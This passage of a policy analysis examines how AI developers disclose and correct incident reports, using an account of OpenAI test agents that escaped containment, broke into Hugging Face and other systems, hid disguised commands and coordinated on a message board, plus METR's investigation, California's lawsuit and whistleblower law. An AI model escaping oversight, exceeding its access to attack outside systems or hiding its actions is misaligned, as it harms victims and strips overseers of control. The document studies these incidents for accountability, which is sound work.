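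### The SolarWinds case

The SEC had already sued SolarWinds itself, along with its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It accused them of overstating the company's security before the attack and of playing down the attack afterwards.

The second accusation concerned a report SolarWinds filed on 14 December 2020, two days after learning about the malicious code. The company wrote that the code "could potentially" let an attacker compromise customers' servers. According to the SEC, SolarWinds already knew that attackers had entered some customers' systems that way.

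In July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed that claim and most of the others. He declined to treat one cautious phrase as fraud because the filing, read as a whole, had conveyed how serious the attack was. It told investors that hackers had tampered with the company's main product and that up to 18,000 customers might have installed the compromised version. The share price fell by more than 16% that day. The judge also considered that SolarWinds was at an early stage of its investigation.

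The only fraud claims that survived concerned a statement on SolarWinds' website describing strong password rules and access controls, which employees allegedly knew the company did not follow. The statement had been online for years, so haste could not excuse it. In November 2025 the SEC dropped what remained of the case and gave up the right to bring it again, so no court decided whether the statement was fraudulent.

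The ruling protects early reports to a sensible degree. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's post of 21 July deserves some leniency about the details of the break-in, because it disclosed the central and very embarrassing fact that OpenAI's models were responsible. It deserves less leniency about the missing alerts, which OpenAI could have mentioned without investigating them.

### Silence, half-truths and the duty to correct

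In securities law, many US courts recognise a *duty to correct*, which applies when a company learns that a statement of fact it made in good faith was untrue at the time. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted this duty but rejected a separate *duty to update* statements that were true when made but that later events made misleading. Other courts have accepted a narrow duty to update, so the law on updating is unsettled.

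Larch's claim that the agent saw only file names was already false when the company published it on 19 March. Larch would have a duty to correct it after finding the copied records. If Larch had truthfully reported that the stolen passwords had not been used, and a criminal then used one in April, only a duty to update would require it to tell anyone. The accounting firm would need to know in both cases, so an AI rule should include both a duty to correct and a duty to update.

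Neither duty applies to a company that never made a statement. The Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024) shows how much this matters. A Macquarie subsidiary stored fuel oil, including a high-sulphur type that new international shipping rules would largely push out of the market from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss those rules in its filings. When it announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its shares fell about 41%, and Moab, an investor, sued.

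Moab argued that leaving out the threat was misleading because securities regulations required Macquarie to disclose it. The Court unanimously ruled that a "pure omission" does not violate the part of the anti-fraud rule that Moab relied on, even if another regulation required the disclosure. That part covers false statements and half-truths, which are true statements that mislead because they leave out something important. The Court likened a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to telling them only that he had dessert.

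By this distinction, OpenAI's silence in June about its escaped agents was a pure omission. Its July sentence about internal detection is closer to the child who admits to dessert. (OpenAI was not a listed company, and nobody has shown that the sentence misled an investor, so this is a comparison and not a legal conclusion.)

The distinction is reasonable for lawsuits, since almost any company could have told investors more. But it creates a poor incentive, because a developer that says nothing about an incident runs less legal risk than one that publishes part of the story. A duty to correct increases that difference in risk unless the developer also has a duty to publish.

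### A workable correction rule

A correction rule for public reports needs six parts:

- **Date.** The correction carries the day on which the developer published it, and the original keeps its own date.
- **Place.** The correction appears beside the sentence it changes, as well as in a list at the top of the page. People miss qualifications that are somewhere else. METR explained in a footnote that its agreed period began on 26 June, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for a review of 7 to 13 July only.
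- **Old and new text.** Readers can see both versions without searching an edit history. Passwords and personal data published by mistake are the exception, and there a label should show what kind of material the developer removed.
- **Reason.** The developer states whether it is fixing an error, an omission, vague wording or a conclusion that new evidence has changed, and when it first had the information.
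- **Notice.** Anyone the change affects hears about it directly, including bystanders whom the old version wrongly implicated.
- **Deadline.** The developer publishes the correction within three days of having information that shows a factual statement to be wrong or misleading. It tells affected parties within one day if they may need to act. Revised explanations can wait for the next scheduled report.

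Like the deadline for the first report, the deadline for a correction should depend on what staff know. It should run from the moment anyone working on the incident has information that contradicts the report. Fixes to spelling and layout don't need a notice, but a change does if it could alter what a victim should do, or how a reader judges the harm, the cause or the developer's response.

Vague wording needs slightly different treatment because later facts won't contradict it. The developer should replace a phrase such as "a few" with a number or a range by the next scheduled report, or explain why it can't.

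Larch could write its correction in four sentences: "We corrected this report on 21 March. On 19 March we wrote that the agent appeared to have seen only file names. It copied 300 client records. We found this in server logs on 20 March and have told the firm."

Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to correct "pre-release" by 24 July, four days before it did. It would also have had to add the earlier alerts by 24 July if the people working on the incident knew about them when the post went up. If they didn't, the latest defensible date to start counting from is 5 August, when OpenAI described the July outage at the Black Hat conference. The correction would then have been due on 8 August, 18 days before the technical report.

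### Would the rule punish early candour?

A developer that publishes on the third day will make more mistakes than one that waits for two months, and every visible correction gives journalists and lawyers something to quote. Companies might respond by publishing later, or by hedging every sentence so heavily that none can turn out to be wrong. Peirce and Uyeda's warning about defensive disclosure applies here too.

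The summer's reports suggest that the burden of correction depends more on how a company writes than on how early it publishes. Hugging Face said in its first report that it did not know which model the attacker had used, so it had nothing to retract when OpenAI identified it. The trouble came from confident explanations, with phrases such as "all evidence suggests", and from descriptions that left out facts the company already had. A developer can avoid the first problem by marking what it has confirmed, what is its own interpretation and what it doesn't know. Dubach uses similar labels and adds a fourth for claims since corrected.

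Honest labels won't prevent every mistake, so the rule also has to distinguish mistakes from concealment. A correction based on new evidence should carry no penalty if it arrives on time, and a regulator should not treat the number of corrections as a measure of dishonesty. The rule should make it easy to publish corrections like Anthropic's September report, which withdrew the company's earlier claim about what its models had believed and explained why. A developer that hid a fact it already had should not gain protection just because it published quickly.

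Even without fines, a company may still find five public corrections more embarrassing than one late, polished report, and the 2026 cases are too few to show how developers would behave under a binding rule. A fixed date for the first report reduces this problem, because a developer can't avoid corrections by waiting until it is certain. It could still publish very little, so the first report also needs compulsory entries.

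## Who can check a report, and what happens if it is false or missing?

Hugging Face and Modal could correct parts of the July story because they had their own logs. But only OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, so nobody else could check its explanation of the attack until it let three outside investigators read them. The investigators learned a great deal, although OpenAI largely set the terms of their review.

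### Six days at OpenAI

METR sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and contracted Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to join them. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six closely resemble questions METR had proposed a day earlier for such investigations.

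For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could miss an agent that read the message board and then did something else. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back a third time and gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected because each referred to the main message board. Allowing for overlap, they reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in all. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

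The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask staff for each dataset. They also could not run experiments on the prototype behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warned that this reliance could weaken their work, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*. For example, their automated search for disguised commands missed several cases that they found in other ways, so the true share of affected transcripts is probably higher than the 7% they reported.

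OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. METR's confidential version contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing its intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases, so readers can tell which words are the agents' own. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

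### What the investigators left out

The investigation covered what the agents did but not what OpenAI's staff did. OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry, its planned repairs and the full extent of the break-in were out of scope. The alert of 27 June fell within the agreed dates, but nobody from outside examined why staff let the test continue.

OpenAI chose the period of 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the signals from late May and the agents' second takeover of the package server on 19 July. OpenAI said it started the period on 26 June because agents first gained administrator control of the server that day, but METR could not check whether that was the first time.

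METR also had to leave out three questions that were in its own proposal: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It could not investigate whether agents had used the same message board to attack anyone other than Hugging Face. Of the twelve entries a public report needs, METR's work therefore mainly supports those on what the agents did and why. Readers still have only OpenAI's account of the detection path, the remedies and any similar incidents.

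*The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the new details of the attack scary and the limits of the investigation "terrifying". In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) finds METR's report far more revealing than OpenAI's and is disappointed that OpenAI reflected so little on its decision-making and safety culture. METR's report could not make up for this, because OpenAI's decisions were outside its scope.

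METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and its investigators worried that a harsh report would discourage developers from allowing outside investigations in future. They acknowledge that this concern affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They also defend the arrangement, noting that OpenAI answered their questions readily and gave them more data than it had first offered.

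The result supports them to some extent, since METR's published findings corrected OpenAI's July post on the agents' motive. Accepting the terms was also sensible in July, when the likely alternative was no outside investigation. But the terms would make a poor standard for later cases, because even an honest investigator has a reason to go easy on a company whose goodwill they need to get the next invitation.

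### How air-accident investigators work

The US National Transportation Safety Board can investigate an accident without being invited. Federal law lets its investigators enter the site, inspect relevant records, test parts and compel witnesses to testify. The board decides what to ask, including about management.

The board still relies on the companies involved, because they know their aircraft best. Under its party system, the board invites the manufacturer and the airline to contribute engineers, but not lawyers or insurers. In return, the companies must not release information about the investigation without the board's approval. In June 2024 Boeing gave journalists non-public details about the Alaska Airlines panel, so the board cut off Boeing's access to the information the investigators were producing. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company controlled what the investigators could publish.

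The board cannot fine anyone or order repairs, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. These limits encourage companies to cooperate, because they have less to fear from an investigator whose conclusions victims' lawyers can't use. The same limits would suit AI incidents, provided that victims could still obtain the underlying facts.

Even an investigator with legal powers can't recover records that no longer exist. Boeing could find no paperwork showing who had removed the panel at its factory, and the factory's security cameras had recorded over the footage. An AI investigator would face the same problem if a developer had deleted its transcripts. The investigator would also need its own computing power and staff who can interpret an agent's reasoning. Otherwise, it would end up borrowing the developer's models, as METR did.

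The closest equivalent for AI is the European Commission's AI Office. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, and request access to it, including its source code. It could not enforce these powers with fines until 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in. It is also unclear whether the Act applies to a model that a developer uses only internally.

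| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | US air-accident investigators | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basis for access | OpenAI's consent | Federal law | AI Act |
| Who chose the questions | OpenAI and METR | The board | The Commission |
| Records | Copies that OpenAI supplied | Inspection and subpoena | Formal requests |
| Who controls publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information | The board | The Commission, within confidentiality rules |
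| Power to fine | No | No | Yes |

### Three dismissals

Employees can reveal information that an outside investigator may not think to request. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

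The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

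The public can't judge the two accounts without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator information it needs. Either way, the dismissals may make outside checking harder. METR's investigators relied on nine researchers who spoke to them freely, and researchers may be more guarded in future investigations.

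Existing law would protect such conversations only in part. California's SB 53 covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer must not punish them for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response.

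SB 53 protects disclosures only to the state Attorney General, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. It does not protect disclosures to METR or journalists. California's general whistleblower law is broader in that it covers suspected breaches of any law, but it too protects reports mainly to authorities and people inside the company.

The condition about catastrophic risk is another obstacle. An OpenAI employee who knew about the takeover of DSEwiki could hardly have been sure that some 17,000 posts on a dormant website posed a specific and substantial danger to the public. OpenAI's silence about the takeover also did not clearly break SB 53, so an employee who reported only the silence might not have been protected.

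### Fines under the AI laws

In California, a large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation if it hides a reportable incident. Only the Attorney General can sue for this penalty. Smaller frontier developers also have to report critical safety incidents, but the penalty does not apply to them.

For a large company, $1 million is very little. Reporting its break-in would cost Larch, the invented developer, about $5 million in lost contracts. On Laube and Böhme's reasoning, Larch would stay silent whenever that cost exceeded the expected penalty. Even if the state were certain to catch it:

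100% × $1 million = $1 million, a fifth of the cost of reporting

A real company would also risk a scandal if the concealment came out, which could cost it far more than the fine. But the fine alone would deter only companies that had little to lose by reporting. New York's RAISE Act raises the maximum to $3 million for repeat violations, which is still less than Larch's $5 million. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information. A company with $10 billion in revenue could owe $300 million.

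SB 53 also punishes some false statements, which matters more for public reports. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

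This ban covers general assurances better than accounts of a particular incident. If a developer falsely claimed that it tested dangerous models under constant supervision, the state could argue that it had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. The state would have a harder time challenging OpenAI's July sentence about discovering the activity internally, because the sentence was literally true and concerned an incident that California considered too small to report.

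The rule about frameworks has its own weakness, because developers write the frameworks and can reduce their risk of a fine by promising less or writing less clearly. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only when high hacking ability came with long-range autonomy, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

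### California sues OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and its company, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit is California's largest case over the summer's incidents, and it does not rest mainly on SB 53.

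The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring described in its safety framework. The state still has to prove these allegations.

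California's most important allegation for public reporting is that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI had published several of its cases in batches, including six on 16 September, when it also introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

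If both figures use the same definition, OpenAI told the public about roughly a third of the cases it knew of. But the figures may not be comparable, because OpenAI could have combined several losses of control in one published incident, as Anthropic did when it counted six runs as three incidents. Some of the unpublished cases might also have affected nobody outside the company. Only a list with a line or two on each case would show whether either explanation is right, and the state alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

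That refusal is part of a wider accusation of obstruction. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is true, an authority with legal powers received less useful evidence in about six weeks than METR obtained in six days by agreement. OpenAI had a reason to treat the two differently, since only the Attorney General can use the evidence against the company in court.

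The state's account also conflicts with OpenAI's on one point. According to the complaint, OpenAI claimed it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August report, OpenAI wrote that its responders found Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' files and then contacted the company, which confirmed the link. The difference is small, but OpenAI's internal records should show which version is right.

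*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all disclosed or confirmed break-ins by their own models, so it is fair to ask why the state has sued only one developer. But this objection does not answer the claim that OpenAI misled the public, and if every lab knew of the danger, the Hugging Face hack was easier to foresee.

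Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that OpenAI also cites its technical report, its notices to affected organisations and the independent report as evidence of openness. The independent report is good evidence that OpenAI let outsiders study its agents, but it can't show that OpenAI's monitoring was adequate, because METR agreed not to assess the company's safeguards.

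Six days after filing the lawsuit, Bonta repeated in a newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

### Two old laws and a new kind of accident

The state relies on two laws that long predate AI agents. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To win on fraud, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that any customer relied on them. The ban on unlawful practices also lets the state use breaches of other laws as part of its case.

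Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community or a large number of people share. California used it against former makers of lead paint, which had promoted the paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. They settled in 2019 for $305 million. The state similarly alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous. This case is less obvious because lead paint was still on the walls of a great many homes, whereas break-ins at a handful of organisations may not harm a right everyone shares. The state responds that OpenAI's tests threaten any computer connected to the internet.

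For each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, the state seeks $2,500 from each defendant. What OpenAI might owe depends mostly on how a court counts violations:

| Assumption | Calculation | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten misleading statements, each counted once | 10 × 2 defendants × $2,500 | $50,000 |
| One misleading statement, counted once for each of 100,000 readers | 100,000 × 2 defendants × $2,500 | $500 million |

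Courts have used the second kind of count. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The courts counted roughly 240,000 violations, based largely on how many marketing materials the company distributed, and set the penalty at $1,250 per violation. OpenAI's case would differ because its safety statements were not sales leaflets, and its lawyers would presumably argue for a much lower count.

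The state also asks the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up the profits from them, repay money it obtained improperly and remove the danger to the public. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than any fine.

### What consumer law can and can't do

States use general consumer law here because it has no injury threshold like the one in SB 53. It was already the law they usually used against AI companies. In June, Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, though that case concerned harm to ChatGPT's users, not escaped agents. Boone counts at least eight states that were suing OpenAI over its chatbot before California filed its case.

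Such a lawsuit can expose facts that no voluntary report contained. The figure of more than 80 losses of control became public only because the state questioned OpenAI during an investigation. If the case continues, the state can also demand internal documents and question staff under oath about the missed alerts, which METR could not do. But much of that evidence may stay confidential, and a settlement could end the case before the public sees it.

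Consumer law is much less useful for getting the first report published. It sets no deadline and doesn't list what the report must contain. A victim whose passwords an agent has stolen can't wait for an attorney general to open an investigation, serve a subpoena and file a complaint. In California that process took until just over four months after the break-in, even though the incident was world news within days.

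The emphasis on misleading statements also gives companies a reason to say less. OpenAI had warned about AI cyberattacks for years and described its safeguards in public, and the state now quotes those assurances against it. A developer that had promised nothing would be harder to accuse of deception, even if its agents had done the same damage. The state could still sue such a developer under the bans on unfair practices and public nuisances, but it would have to persuade a court that the testing itself was wrongful.

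Even if the lawsuit succeeded and a judge ordered OpenAI to publish its incidents, the order would not bind other developers, such as Meta or Google. They might change their behaviour to avoid a similar lawsuit, but they would have to guess from one court's decision what they ought to report.

### Other investigations

Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, according to the CBS News story *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

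Later that month the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported, and told the company that people at other AI developers had received similar demands. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could be costly and force changes to how it designs its models. Anthropic was investigated even though its July report was fuller than OpenAI's first post. If the FTC treated early disclosure only as a source of evidence, other companies would have a reason to disclose less.

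The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices without a new AI law. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. This test fits a misled ChatGPT customer better than the break-in at Hugging Face, though the agency has long treated small businesses as consumers too.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order that sets rules for the company, often for 20 years, and can seek large penalties if the company breaks them. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. These orders often require regular assessments by an outside firm. An order against OpenAI or Anthropic could make independent checking compulsory for the first time, although the company would normally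 choose and pay the assessor.

While the FTC's investigation is open, an executive at OpenAI or Anthropic who conceals a relevant containment failure from the agency could face the same obstruction charge as Uber's Joe Sullivan, even if no AI law requires the company to report the failure.
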